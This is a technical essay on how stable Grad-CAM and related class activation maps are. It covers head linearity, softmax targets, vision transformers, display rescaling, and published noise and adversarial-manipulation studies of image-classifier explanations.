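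Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM is that it also works on networks whose heads are more complicated than one averaging step and one linear layer, but those are the networks in which its weights can depend on the image. The weights are certain to be stable on a network with CAM's own head, where CAM would give the same map without a gradient.

Choosing an earlier layer has a similar effect, because every layer above it becomes part of the head. If a user of ResNet-50 takes the feature maps from one stage before the last, the head contains nine more convolutional layers with their ReLUs, and the channel weights are no longer constants. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers in a 200-layer ResNet and found small differences between the Grad-CAM maps of most adjacent layers, with larger differences wherever the network shrinks its feature maps. Eshghi and colleagues list noisy gradients in shallow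 layers among the known weaknesses of the gradient-based methods. At the extreme, if a user treated the image's three colour channels as the feature maps, the head would be the entire network and the objection would apply in full.

### From a local slope to zero activation

Apart from its changing gradient, a non-linear head can also mislead because Grad-CAM's term α_k A^k multiplies a slope by an entire activation. If a score rises by 0.5 for every unit of activation and the activation is 4, the product of 2 is the amount the score would lose if the activation fell to zero and the slope stayed at 0.5 throughout. But Grad-CAM measures the slope only where the activation is 4.

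*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. It treats each position in the feature maps as a player in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. The Shapley value is a standard way of dividing such a payoff. A player's share is the amount it adds to the payoff when players join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large map because each additional position doubles the number of subsets.

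Cai therefore replaces the payoff with its first-order Taylor expansion around the full set of activations. Under that approximation, a position always adds its gradients times its activations, whichever positions came before it, so that amount is its Shapley value. Grad-CAM computes the same quantity but averages the gradients over each feature map. The result is exact when the layer sits directly below global average pooling and the output is the class score.

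In the two-cell example with the maximum head, removing the left cells of both feature maps would lower the score only from 2 to 1.98, because the head would then use the right cells. The map (2, 0) implies that the score would fall to 0. Removing the right cells would not change the score, which is consistent with the map.

The exact Shapley value of each position is its average contribution over the two orders in which the positions can be added. The left position adds 2 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, which averages to 1.01. The right position adds 1.98 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.99. The perturbation swaps the two values, so the exact map goes from (1.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.01), while Grad-CAM's goes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Over the full range from zero activation to the present one, the head responds to the two images in almost the same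 way. Only its slope at the present activations differs, and Grad-CAM applies that slope to the whole range.

Under the additive head, the slope is the same everywhere, so extrapolating it to zero activation gives the feature's true contribution. When the head is saturated, the slope is near zero, and so is the product of slope and activation, even for a feature that contributed a great deal.

### Logits or probabilities

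Even with a linear head, the weights stay constant only if Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score before softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for image classifiers in the original method, but for a captioning network they used the log probability of the caption. Lerma and Lucas (2023) also found software that uses the class probability, as they report in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*

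Write p_c for the probability of class c and y_i for the score of class i. As Lerma and Lucas derive, the slope of the softmax function is

∂p_c/∂y_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i)

where δ_ic is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. With a linear head, the slope of y_i with respect to each cell of feature map k is w_k^i/Z, where w_k^i is the weight of that feature map for class i. Chaining the two together gives the channel weight

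α_k = (p_c/Z) · (w_k^c − Σ_i p_i w_k^i)

The sum in the bracket is the probability-weighted average of feature map k's weights over all classes. A feature map therefore gets a large channel weight if its weight for class c is larger than its weights for the classes to which the network assigns high probability for this image. These probabilities vary from image to image, so the channel weights do too.

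Suppose a network distinguishes dogs, wolves and cats. Feature map 1 has weights of 1, 1 and 0 for these classes, and feature map 2 has 1, 0 and 1. If the network gives a photograph a 50% probability of dog and 50% of wolf, the bracket for "dog" is 0 for feature map 1 and 0.5 for feature map 2. If the probabilities are 50% dog and 50% cat, these values swap. The explanation of the dog score gives both feature maps equal weight in both cases.

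Softmax is smooth, so these weights change continuously with the probabilities. With only two classes, this dependence does not affect the displayed heatmap, because the bracket becomes the other class's probability times a fixed difference of weights. Changing the input image then only multiplies all the channel weights by a common factor, which rescaling for display removes.

The same reasoning explains why Lerma and Lucas found that Grad-CAM maps for the logarithm of the probability were hardly distinguishable from those for the probability itself. Taking the logarithm divides every channel weight by p_c, which is again a common factor, so the two maps should match under identical display settings.

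A confident prediction is a harder case because, as p_c approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero for every feature map, and its remaining value depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the other classes. In the dog example, probabilities of 0.999 for dog, 0.0009 for wolf and 0.0001 for cat give brackets of 0.0001 and 0.0009. Swapping the wolf and cat probabilities swaps the brackets, so the displayed map could shift from one feature to the other while the probability of dog stays at 0.999. However, the difference between the wolf and cat scores would have to change by about 4.4 for this to happen, which is not a tiny change.

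Explaining the logits also has a drawback. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the image, it can completely change the logits' gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that uses this by altering a network so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. The altered network gave the same probabilities. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits, which should have located a soccer ball, were strongly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

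The attack requires access to the network, but Lerma and Lucas point out that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with equal probabilities and different logit gradients. They generally favour explaining probabilities, but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish when the prediction is confident. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, and noted that the field has no clear convention. For stability alone, the logit is the safer target on a network with a linear head, because using it removes the gradient change altogether. The drawback is that the explanation then includes whatever the class scores have in common, which has no effect on the prediction.

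### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM assumes the network has feature maps, which a vision transformer does not have in the usual sense. The transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then repeatedly mix the tokens by self-attention, which updates each token with information from the others according to how well they match. A standard vision transformer also has a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, and the final classification layer uses only that token.

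To apply Grad-CAM, one must choose which of a model's many intermediate quantities to use as the feature map. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places to take it from within each layer. One can then weight the feature map by the gradients of the patch tokens or by the gradient of the class token. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, a standard model, these choices alone give 144 possible maps for the same image and class. In Wall and colleagues' examples for a photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

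Most researchers do not report which map they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and only 26 justified the adaptation or named an earlier one they followed. Another 101 cited nothing beyond the original Grad-CAM paper or related methods for convolutional networks. The search covered two open-access collections and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but this omission is widespread.

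A standard vision transformer has no equivalent of ResNet-50's last block. Its classification layer does not use the patch tokens output by the last layer, so these tokens have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. Maps weighted by these gradients can therefore come out nearly blank.

To get a usable map, the user has to choose a layer early enough that the patch tokens still feed into the class token. The head then includes self-attention, which computes its mixing proportions with a softmax, as well as a small neural network and normalisation steps that divide each token by its own spread. All of these are non-linear, so the channel weights depend on the image. Wall and colleagues also found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one, but using an earlier layer makes the head longer, so the gradient can change more.

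Some transformers have no class token and instead average all their patch tokens at the end. These are closer to the linear case, although a normalisation step usually remains between the tokens and the score. How far the objection applies to a Grad-CAM map of a vision transformer therefore depends on the model, the layer, the quantity used as the feature map and how the weights were computed.

### Small changes in weak maps

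Rescaling a heatmap, the last step before anyone looks at it, can make a small change look large whatever the architecture. Suppose a perturbation changes a two-cell map from (0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02). Each cell changes by only 0.01, but dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the viewer sees the bright spot switch sides. The formula that Wall and colleagues give as typical subtracts the smallest value first, which makes the two maps (1, 0) and (0, 1).

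Dividing a Grad-CAM map by its peak magnifies small differences when the peak is low. A change of 0.01 takes up 0.5% of the brightness range in a map that peaks at 2, which is too little to notice, but 50% in a map that peaks at 0.02. In a ResNet, this can happen through changes in the features alone, with no change in the gradients, if the positive and negative contributions to a class nearly cancel and leave only a faint map.

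Faint maps are most likely when the image contains no evidence for the class or when the gradient has almost vanished, as it can with a saturated head, a probability close to 1, or the last layer of a vision transformer. The resulting flips will count as instability if a researcher compares rescaled maps, but they barely show up in the raw values.

The absolute size of a map's values is useful information. In one of their localisation tests, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's five highest-ranked classes and rejected any class whose map peaked below a threshold. With Grad-CAM, 70.58% of the decisions were correct, compared with 60.30% for a competing method. The test would not have worked on rescaled maps, because they all peak at 1.

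## How much do Grad-CAM maps change under ordinary image noise?

The network's head determines whether Grad-CAM's channel weights can change, but how much real maps change under camera noise or JPEG compression has to be measured. Researchers usually compute an image's map, perturb the image at random, compute the map again and compare the two. No single number captures the difference between two heatmaps, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same pair.

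### Ways to measure the change

One measure compares only the brightest cells in each map, for example the top 20%. It divides the number of cells in both sets by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets score about 0.11 because they share 4% of the cells and together cover 36%. This is close to how people read a heatmap, but the result depends on the cut-off. If a map has one sharp peak on a flat background, most of its top 20% consists of background cells with nearly equal values, and very faint noise can change which of them are included. The score also stays the same if the peak moves from one end of the bright area to the other.

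Rank correlation, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to compare Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, compares how two maps order all their cells by value. It is −1 if one map reverses the order of the other. Cells in the dark background count as much as cells on the object, and the size of a change doesn't count at all. When the two-cell map from earlier changes from (2, 1.98) to (1.95, 1.98), the correlation between the two maps is −1, even though the first cell fell by only 0.05.

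Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image-quality research, compares the heatmaps as pictures. It slides a small window over both maps, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it, and averages the results. Windows that are dark in both maps match almost perfectly, so when most of the picture is dark, the score can stay high even if a small bright spot has moved to a different object.

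Maximum sensitivity is the max-sensitivity mentioned earlier. For the map M(x) of an image x and perturbations δ up to size r, it is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖

Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they draw some at random and report the largest change they find. This is a lower bound on the true maximum, and more draws can only raise it, so a maximum-sensitivity figure means little without the perturbation radius and the number of draws. The measure also mixes changes in brightness with changes in location. Doubling every value in a map counts as a large change, even though the two maps look identical after rescaling.

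Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a measure for comparing ranked lists, which Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, apply to heatmaps. They divide the image into segments, which are patches of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects, and rank the segments by the map's average brightness in each. For every depth d they then compare the top d segments of the two rankings:

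RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) · (number of segments in both top-d lists) / d

With p = 0.9, the value they use, each depth counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight. Swapping only the two brightest segments gives an RBO of 0.9, because the lists disagree only at depth 1. Two unrelated rankings of 120 segments would score about 0.08. RBO gives the most weight to the bright areas without a cut-off. However, it doesn't detect movement within a segment, and if the two brightest segments are nearly tied, swapping them can lower the score as much as a real change would.

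Sarkar and colleagues give an example in which RBO disagrees with the stability ratio, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image. For one photograph of a cat or dog, a slightly changed map had an RBO of 0.779 and a stability ratio of 0.289. A map that had changed much more had a lower RBO, 0.502, as it should. But its stability ratio was also lower, at 0.237, which would normally indicate a more stable map. They treat this as a flaw in the ratio. However, the ratio falls whenever the change in the image grows by a larger factor than the change in the map, so it may instead reflect how much the map changes per unit of noise.

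### Six CAM methods on five datasets

Sarkar and colleagues tested ResNet-50, VGG-19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer on 1,000 images each from ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pets, Dogs vs. Cats, Caltech and a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They perturbed the images with four kinds of random noise, two kinds of blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks.

They compared Grad-CAM with five relatives:

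- Grad-CAM++ gives the positions in a feature map unequal weight when it combines their gradients, and uses only positive gradients.
- HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient.
- XGradCAM averages the gradients but gives more weight to cells with higher activations.
- Ablation-CAM uses no gradient. It removes each feature map in turn and uses the drop in the score as the weight.
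- EigenCAM displays the main pattern that the feature maps have in common, whatever the class.

The paper's robustness score assumes that a good map changes when the predicted class changes and otherwise stays the same. The score is the product of consistency and responsiveness. *Consistency* is the median RBO over the images whose predicted class stayed the same. *Responsiveness* is the probability that a random image whose predicted class changed has a lower RBO than a random image whose class did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

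These are the scores on ImageNet under Gaussian noise:

| Method | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 | VGG-19 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.428 | 0.426 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.382 | 0.379 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.368 |
| XGradCAM | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.258 |
| EigenCAM | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.236 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.232 |

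Grad-CAM's score of 0.374 on ResNet-50 is the product of consistency and responsiveness, so it does not mean that the maps are 37% stable. Fairly stable maps whose changes are unrelated to the prediction (consistency 0.75, responsiveness 0.5) would score about the same as unstable maps that change even more when the prediction changes (consistency 0.4, responsiveness 0.94). The tables contain only the product. If responsiveness is no worse than chance (0.5), consistency could be anywhere from 0.374 to 0.75.

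A higher score isn't necessarily better, either. A method that drew the same heatmap for every image would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5. Its score would be 0.5, higher than any in the table or the rest of the study's main comparison, where the highest is 0.481.

EigenCAM's scores are hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues describe its maps as almost unchanged by noise and largely unresponsive to changes of class, which should give it a score near 0.5. A score of 0.215 with nearly constant maps would require a responsiveness of about 0.2, far worse than guessing.

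#### Mild noise and adversarial attacks

The type of perturbation hardly affects the results. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the eight scores range from 0.364 for adversarial attacks to 0.378 for salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white. The reported spread of each score is 0.03 to 0.06, several times the difference between most of the scores.

This could have ordinary explanations. A stronger perturbation changes more predictions, and those images drop out of the consistency calculation, which leaves the images the network handles most securely. A rise in responsiveness could also offset a fall in consistency when the two are multiplied. The attacks in this study were also designed to change the prediction, not to move the map.

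A perturbation labeled "mild" can be larger than one labeled "adversarial". The medium Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.006, or a standard deviation of about 0.08, while the weakest attack changed each pixel by at most 0.01. If both figures refer to a brightness range from 0 to 1, the noise was much larger.

Sarkar and colleagues report results at low, medium and high strength for eight perturbations and six methods on ResNet-50. In all 48 combinations, the medium and high levels have the same score and the same spread to every printed digit, which would almost never happen if they had been measured separately.

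The low level of motion blur has a kernel size of 1, which averages each pixel over a window one pixel wide and so leaves the image unchanged. Every map should be identical to the original, giving a consistency of 1. No prediction could change, so responsiveness would be undefined. Yet Grad-CAM's reported score at this level is 0.384, almost the same as its 0.386 for mild JPEG compression. If "kernel size" has its usual meaning, the 0.384 cannot have come from the procedure the study describes.

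#### Three methods that should agree

ResNet-50 allows another check, because Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM must all produce the same heatmap in this setup. The maps came from the output of the network's last block, directly below global average pooling, so every cell within a feature map has the same gradient. HiResCAM's cell-by-cell gradients therefore equal Grad-CAM's average, and so does XGradCAM's weighted average. The three heatmaps are also identical if the gradient comes from the class probability instead of the logit.

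Identical heatmaps should have identical robustness scores, but the table shows 0.374, 0.344 and 0.236. InceptionV3 also pools directly above the chosen layer, and its three scores differ by similar amounts. Either the implementation differed from the description or the scores measure something other than the maps.

Some scores are also identical where they should differ. All 48 mean scores for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 match those for the ordinary ResNet-50 to three decimals, although the two networks have different weights. In a separate comparison with methods that average over noise, the scores listed for SmoothGrad are the same as those listed elsewhere for Grad-CAM, and EigenCAM's are the same as XGradCAM's.

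The study has so many inconsistencies that I would not rely on its numbers or its ranking of the six methods. We also can't use its scores to determine whether a linear head makes Grad-CAM more stable in practice, because the metric gives different scores to three identical heatmaps. VGG-19, whose head contains two ReLU layers, scores 0.379, between the two pooling networks at 0.374 and 0.382, but for the same reason this isn't evidence that the head makes no difference.

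#### The vision transformer

Grad-CAM scores higher on the vision transformer (0.412) than on ResNet-50 (0.374), as do the other methods. Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless call the transformer's maps inherently less stable than those from convolutional networks.

The claim refers to the spread of the scores. Grad-CAM's ImageNet score under Gaussian noise has a spread of 0.06 on the transformer and 0.04 on ResNet-50, and HiResCAM's spread on the transformer reaches 0.09 under some perturbations. A wide spread means that some maps hold up well and others badly, not that the average map changes more. A user with a single image might reasonably worry about the spread, because it makes the average a less reliable guide to that one map, but the claim should be described as one about predictability.

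The choice of layer also affects the comparison. The transformer's maps came from the normalisation step at the start of the last block, before that block's self-attention and small neural network, while the convolutional maps came from the end of the convolutional layers. Even reliable scores would therefore have compared different kinds of head (the layers between the map and the class score) as well as different architectures.

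#### Medical images

The skin-lesion dataset contains close-up photographs in seven diagnostic categories. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on it than on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (0.386 vs. 0.374 under Gaussian noise, and 0.371 vs. 0.364 under adversarial attack), but the differences are well within the spread.

This would be weak evidence about medical use even without the problems in the tables. Sarkar and colleagues describe all four networks as pre-trained on ImageNet and mention no further training on skin lesions. A network used that way would assign a mole to one of ImageNet's everyday categories, and the map would explain that choice instead of a diagnosis. Sarkar and colleagues also left X-ray, CT and MRI images, which differ from ordinary photographs in structure and brightness, for later work.

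### Sensitivity over the course of training

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, tracked how the sensitivity of Grad-CAM maps changed during training. They divided ImageNet into ten sets of 80 classes and trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on each. (ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that borrows design features from vision transformers.) From three of the sets, they selected ten checkpoints per network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For each of the resulting 90 models, they measured the average and maximum change in the maps under small random perturbations.

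Grad-CAM was most sensitive to noise on VGG-16, less so on ResNet-50 and least on ConvNeXt. In the paper's results section, sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but only slightly for ConvNeXt, late in training. According to the abstract, sensitivity instead fell in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt as they improved. The results section is more reliable here because it describes the plotted values directly.

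The Grad-CAM maps changed most on VGG-16, which has a non-linear head, and less on ResNet-50, whose head is nearly linear. This ranking seems at first to support the objection about local gradients.

ConvNeXt doesn't fit this account. Göller and colleagues computed the maps at the last convolutional layer of each network. In ConvNeXt, at least one normalisation step follows that layer, whichever layer counts as the last convolution, and in common implementations a small non-linear network does too. Its head is therefore less linear than ResNet-50's, but its maps were the most stable of the three. ResNet-50's last convolution, taken literally, is inside the final block, before the last ReLU, so the channel weights there are no longer exactly constant. None of the three networks is therefore a clear example of a linear head.

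A difference in map resolution could also produce the same ranking. For an image of the same size, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has four times as many cells as that of the other two networks (14 × 14 against 7 × 7 for a standard input). Finer maps can show small movements that a coarse grid averages away.

VGG-16's maps were the sparsest, with most of the heat on a few cells, while ConvNeXt's remained spread out. A slight shift changes a concentrated map much more than an almost uniform one. Sparseness rose with accuracy in VGG-16 and, less so, in ResNet-50, the same two networks in which sensitivity rose strongly. Part of the rise in sensitivity may therefore reflect sharper maps, which people generally want, rather than less reliable ones.

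The study's second explanation method, CRAFT, gives slight evidence in the other direction. It finds patterns, called concepts, that recur in a layer's activations across many images, and shows where each one occurs. It scores a concept by how much the output varies as the concept's strength varies. CRAFT reversed the order of the networks, with VGG-16 having the lowest sensitivity and ConvNeXt, at high accuracy, the highest.

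CRAFT used activations from the same point in each network. If VGG-16's activations were unusually unstable, its CRAFT maps should have been unstable too. They were stable, which suggests that the changes in VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps came from the channel weights, as the objection predicts. But Göller and colleagues say CRAFT has low sensitivity because combining many concept heatmaps into one smooths the result heavily, and that smoothing could hide unstable activations.

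The study shows that sensitivity to noise differs between architectures but not why, because it doesn't separate the effect of the gradient from that of the feature maps. A simple test would keep the channel weights from the original image, recompute only the feature maps for the noisy copy, and compare the result with the copy's ordinary Grad-CAM map. The difference between the two maps would be the part of the change that comes from the gradient.

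It also doesn't show how large the sensitivity is in everyday terms. Göller and colleagues used Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, but don't state the noise radius or the number of draws. Noise too faint to see could give very different values from coarse grain over the whole picture, and perhaps a different ranking.

### Near-total reordering in a detector of AI-generated photographs

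The most extreme result comes from Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They built a detector to distinguish real product-review photographs from AI-generated ones, and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence in an appeal against the detector's verdict. The detector passes the image through a vision transformer with fixed weights and feeds the output to a small neural network. In some versions, this network also receives measurements of fine image texture.

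For the sensitivity test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 steps from black to white. They defined sensitivity as the largest value of 1 − ρ over the noisy copies, where ρ is the rank correlation between the original map and the noisy copy's map. A value of 0 means the order of importance did not change, and 1 means the two orders are unrelated.

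Over 184 images, the maximum sensitivity was 0.91 to 1.09 across Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, which corresponds to a rank correlation (ρ) between 0.09 and −0.09. After faint noise was added, the order of importance in the worst copy was essentially unrelated to the order in the original. Kuturin and colleagues also tested controls that ignore the detector, and these scored 0 because their maps never change.

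The results give only a single range, so we can't tell where Grad-CAM falls within it. The protocol specifies two noisy copies per image and a subsample of 10 images, which conflicts with the 184 images in the results. Since the "maximum" is taken over only two copies, ordinary draws of noise were enough to scramble the maps, without a long search for a bad case.

How far this result applies to Grad-CAM in general depends on whether its maps identified regions that affected this detector's score before noise was added. Kuturin and colleagues tested this separately by blurring regions of an image in order of their brightness in the map and comparing the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. On 200 locally edited photographs, Grad-CAM's advantage over the random map was 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.053. On 60 fully generated images, it did worse than the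 random map. For 7 of the 200 edited photographs, the Grad-CAM map was zero everywhere.

The cells in a map with so little signal have no stable order of importance. Most of their ranks may depend on tiny differences in value, which noise can easily reverse. Rank correlation depends only on the order, so each reversal counts in full even if the values barely change.

Kuturin and colleagues also do not report whether the predictions stayed the same in the noise test, as the definition of stability requires. Their detectors were sensitive to changes nobody would notice. When they saved the same files in eight different ways, varying the format, the compression and in one case the size, 33.0% of the images crossed the decision threshold of their best detector at least once. For an earlier version, the figure was 59.0%. If the noise also changed predictions, some of the change in the maps was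 a correct response to a different output.

Such a near-total reordering is more likely in this task because evidence that a photograph is AI-generated can lie in faint texture across the whole frame, and noise alters all of it. The same noise leaves the outline of a dog's head intact, so a classifier that recognises dogs by their heads still has a compact object to rely on. The result is therefore good evidence that Grad-CAM can fail badly on a vision transformer trained for this kind of task, but weak evidence of how much the map for a dog would change in an ordinary ResNet.

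## How much can the worst small perturbation change a map?

Random noise covers only a few of the ways an image can change. A map that stays stable under random noise may still change completely under a perturbation designed to change it.

Selvaraju and colleagues based their claim that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial images on one figure. It shows a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. They altered the image slightly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "boxer" 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals.

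Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer" means that its score was about 46 lower than the score for "airliner". The perturbation could have done that by raising the airliner score alone, so the network may still have detected the dog. Grad-CAM explains the boxer score by itself, so in that case its map would probably have changed little.

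The perturbation took "boxer" from more probable than "tiger cat" to about 6,000 times less probable, so at least one of the two scores must have moved by more than 4. Both maps held up, which is some evidence in Grad-CAM's favour. But this is a single image, and Selvaraju and colleagues designed the perturbation to change the prediction, not the map.

### Different maps for images that look the same

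In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for perturbations that would change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and moved each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down at random by the same amount.

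After random changes of size 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. Two randomly chosen sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%, so the maps lost most of their original ranking, but not all of it. The optimised changes disturbed the maps far more, without changing any label or much affecting the network's confidence. In one example, the most important area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

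In the workshop version of the paper, Ghorbani and colleagues reported that random perturbations left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly reshuffled small groups of pixels. Optimised perturbations moved the centre of the map and had a marked effect even at size 2.

Ghorbani and colleagues' main experiments covered simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Integrated gradients was the most robust. All three methods calculate back to individual pixels, so the results don't transfer to Grad-CAM without further argument. The random-noise result is an especially doubtful guide to Grad-CAM, because a 14 × 14 map cannot show a reshuffling of individual pixels.

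### Why a search does more damage than chance

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility with the second derivatives of the class score S. Let H be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for input value i changes as input value j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

For a linear model, H is zero and the gradient map never changes. The Taylor bound used only the largest possible effect of H, but the actual effect depends heavily on the direction of δ.

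Suppose a made-up network reduces an image's 150,528 input values to two weighted sums, u₁ and u₂, and computes the score

S = ½(u₁² + u₂²)

Each sum uses its own half of the input values. All the weights within a sum have the same size, and their squares add up to 1. If w₁ and w₂ are the two lists of weights, the gradient is u₁w₁ + u₂w₂. For an image with u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1, the gradient map is therefore twice as strong on the first half of the inputs as on the second.

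Every input value can then be changed by 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step. If each change goes in the direction that lowers u₁ or raises u₂, more than 75,000 changes add up in each sum, so u₁ falls to about 1 and u₂ rises to about 2. The score is still 2.5, but the map is now twice as strong on the second half.

If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and u₁ and u₂ typically move by only 0.004. The chosen perturbation moves them about 270 times as far as a random one of the same size. Only two directions out of 150,528 affect this gradient, and random noise has almost no component along them. Trained networks presumably have many more sensitive directions, which would explain why even random noise disturbed the maps in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments.

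The simplest model in Ghorbani and colleagues' paper has only one weighted sum, S = g(u). It explains why the size of the gradient can change so much, but not why the bright area moves. With a single sum, a perturbation multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the map looks the same after rescaling. The perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the score most. With two sums these directions can differ, as the paper shows for a two-layer network. A perturbation aimed at the prediction, such as the one in the airliner figure, may therefore be far from the one that would change the map most.

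H is zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network, so the formula describes a smoothed copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with softplus, a curve with a rounded bend instead of a corner. Ghorbani and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the smoothed copy also worked on the original network.

### Sliding along a surface of constant score

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect geometrically. In the made-up network, all images with a score of 2.5 lie on a circle if we plot u₁ against u₂, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that circle. Moving an image along the circle turns the gradient without changing the score. The gradient turns faster when the circle is smaller.

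For a real network, the images with the same score form a curved surface in a space with as many dimensions as there are input values. Let n(p) be the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for two nearby images p and q on the surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ sC · d(p, q)

Here λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the images. The number s sets how sharply the softplus units bend, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length.

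In the example, the circle has a radius of √5 and a curvature of 0.45. The path from (2, 1) to (1, 2) has a length of 1.44, so the scaled gradient can change by at most 0.64. It actually changes by 0.63. On a more crumpled surface, the path between two images can be much longer than the straight line between them, so nearly identical images can have very different gradients.

The theorem bounds how much the map can change but doesn't predict the actual change. The bound is useless for an ordinary ReLU network, because s grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU.

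Dombrowski and colleagues attempted a harder task than Ghorbani and colleagues. They tried to make the explanation of one image match that of an unrelated image. Using VGG-16, they tested six methods that explain individual pixels, with 100 images per method. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The altered explanations closely resembled the targets. For example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. Results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were comparable.

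The six methods included integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. The theorem covers only the plain gradient, so it does not explain why the other methods are also vulnerable. Grad-CAM was not among the six.

### How the argument applies to Grad-CAM

The same argument applies to Grad-CAM's channel weights, but the relevant matrix contains the head's second derivatives with respect to the feature maps. CAM's head is linear, so this matrix is zero and a perturbation can change the map only by changing the feature maps.

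Let v be the gradient, with respect to the image, of one cell of a Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU. A small perturbation δ changes the cell by about v · δ. If every input value moves up or down by ε, the worst choice of signs changes the cell by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of v. Random signs typically change it by about ε times the Euclidean length of v.

If a cell depends equally on all 150,528 input values, the worst perturbation changes it about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as much as a typical random one. The ratio is smaller if the cell depends mainly on part of the image. So even a map with fixed weights can be fragile if the features respond steeply to the image.

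### Tests on CAM and Grad-CAM

Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, tested this case. They trained a small network with CAM's head to recognise German traffic signs, reaching an accuracy of about 92%. For a "no entry" sign, they searched for perturbations that would push the 15 brightest of the map's 576 cells out of the top 15:

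| Largest change per pixel value | In brightness steps (of 255) | Cells still in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.07 | 18 | 3 |

The conversion to brightness steps assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. Half a brightness step replaced one cell, but possibly only because the 15th and 16th cells were nearly tied. Gu and colleagues found that changing the top group tended to take a larger perturbation when the gap between the last cell inside it and the first one outside was larger. Losing 12 cells at 0.07 is a real change in the map, but the search as they describe it doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, so some of that change could reflect a different prediction.

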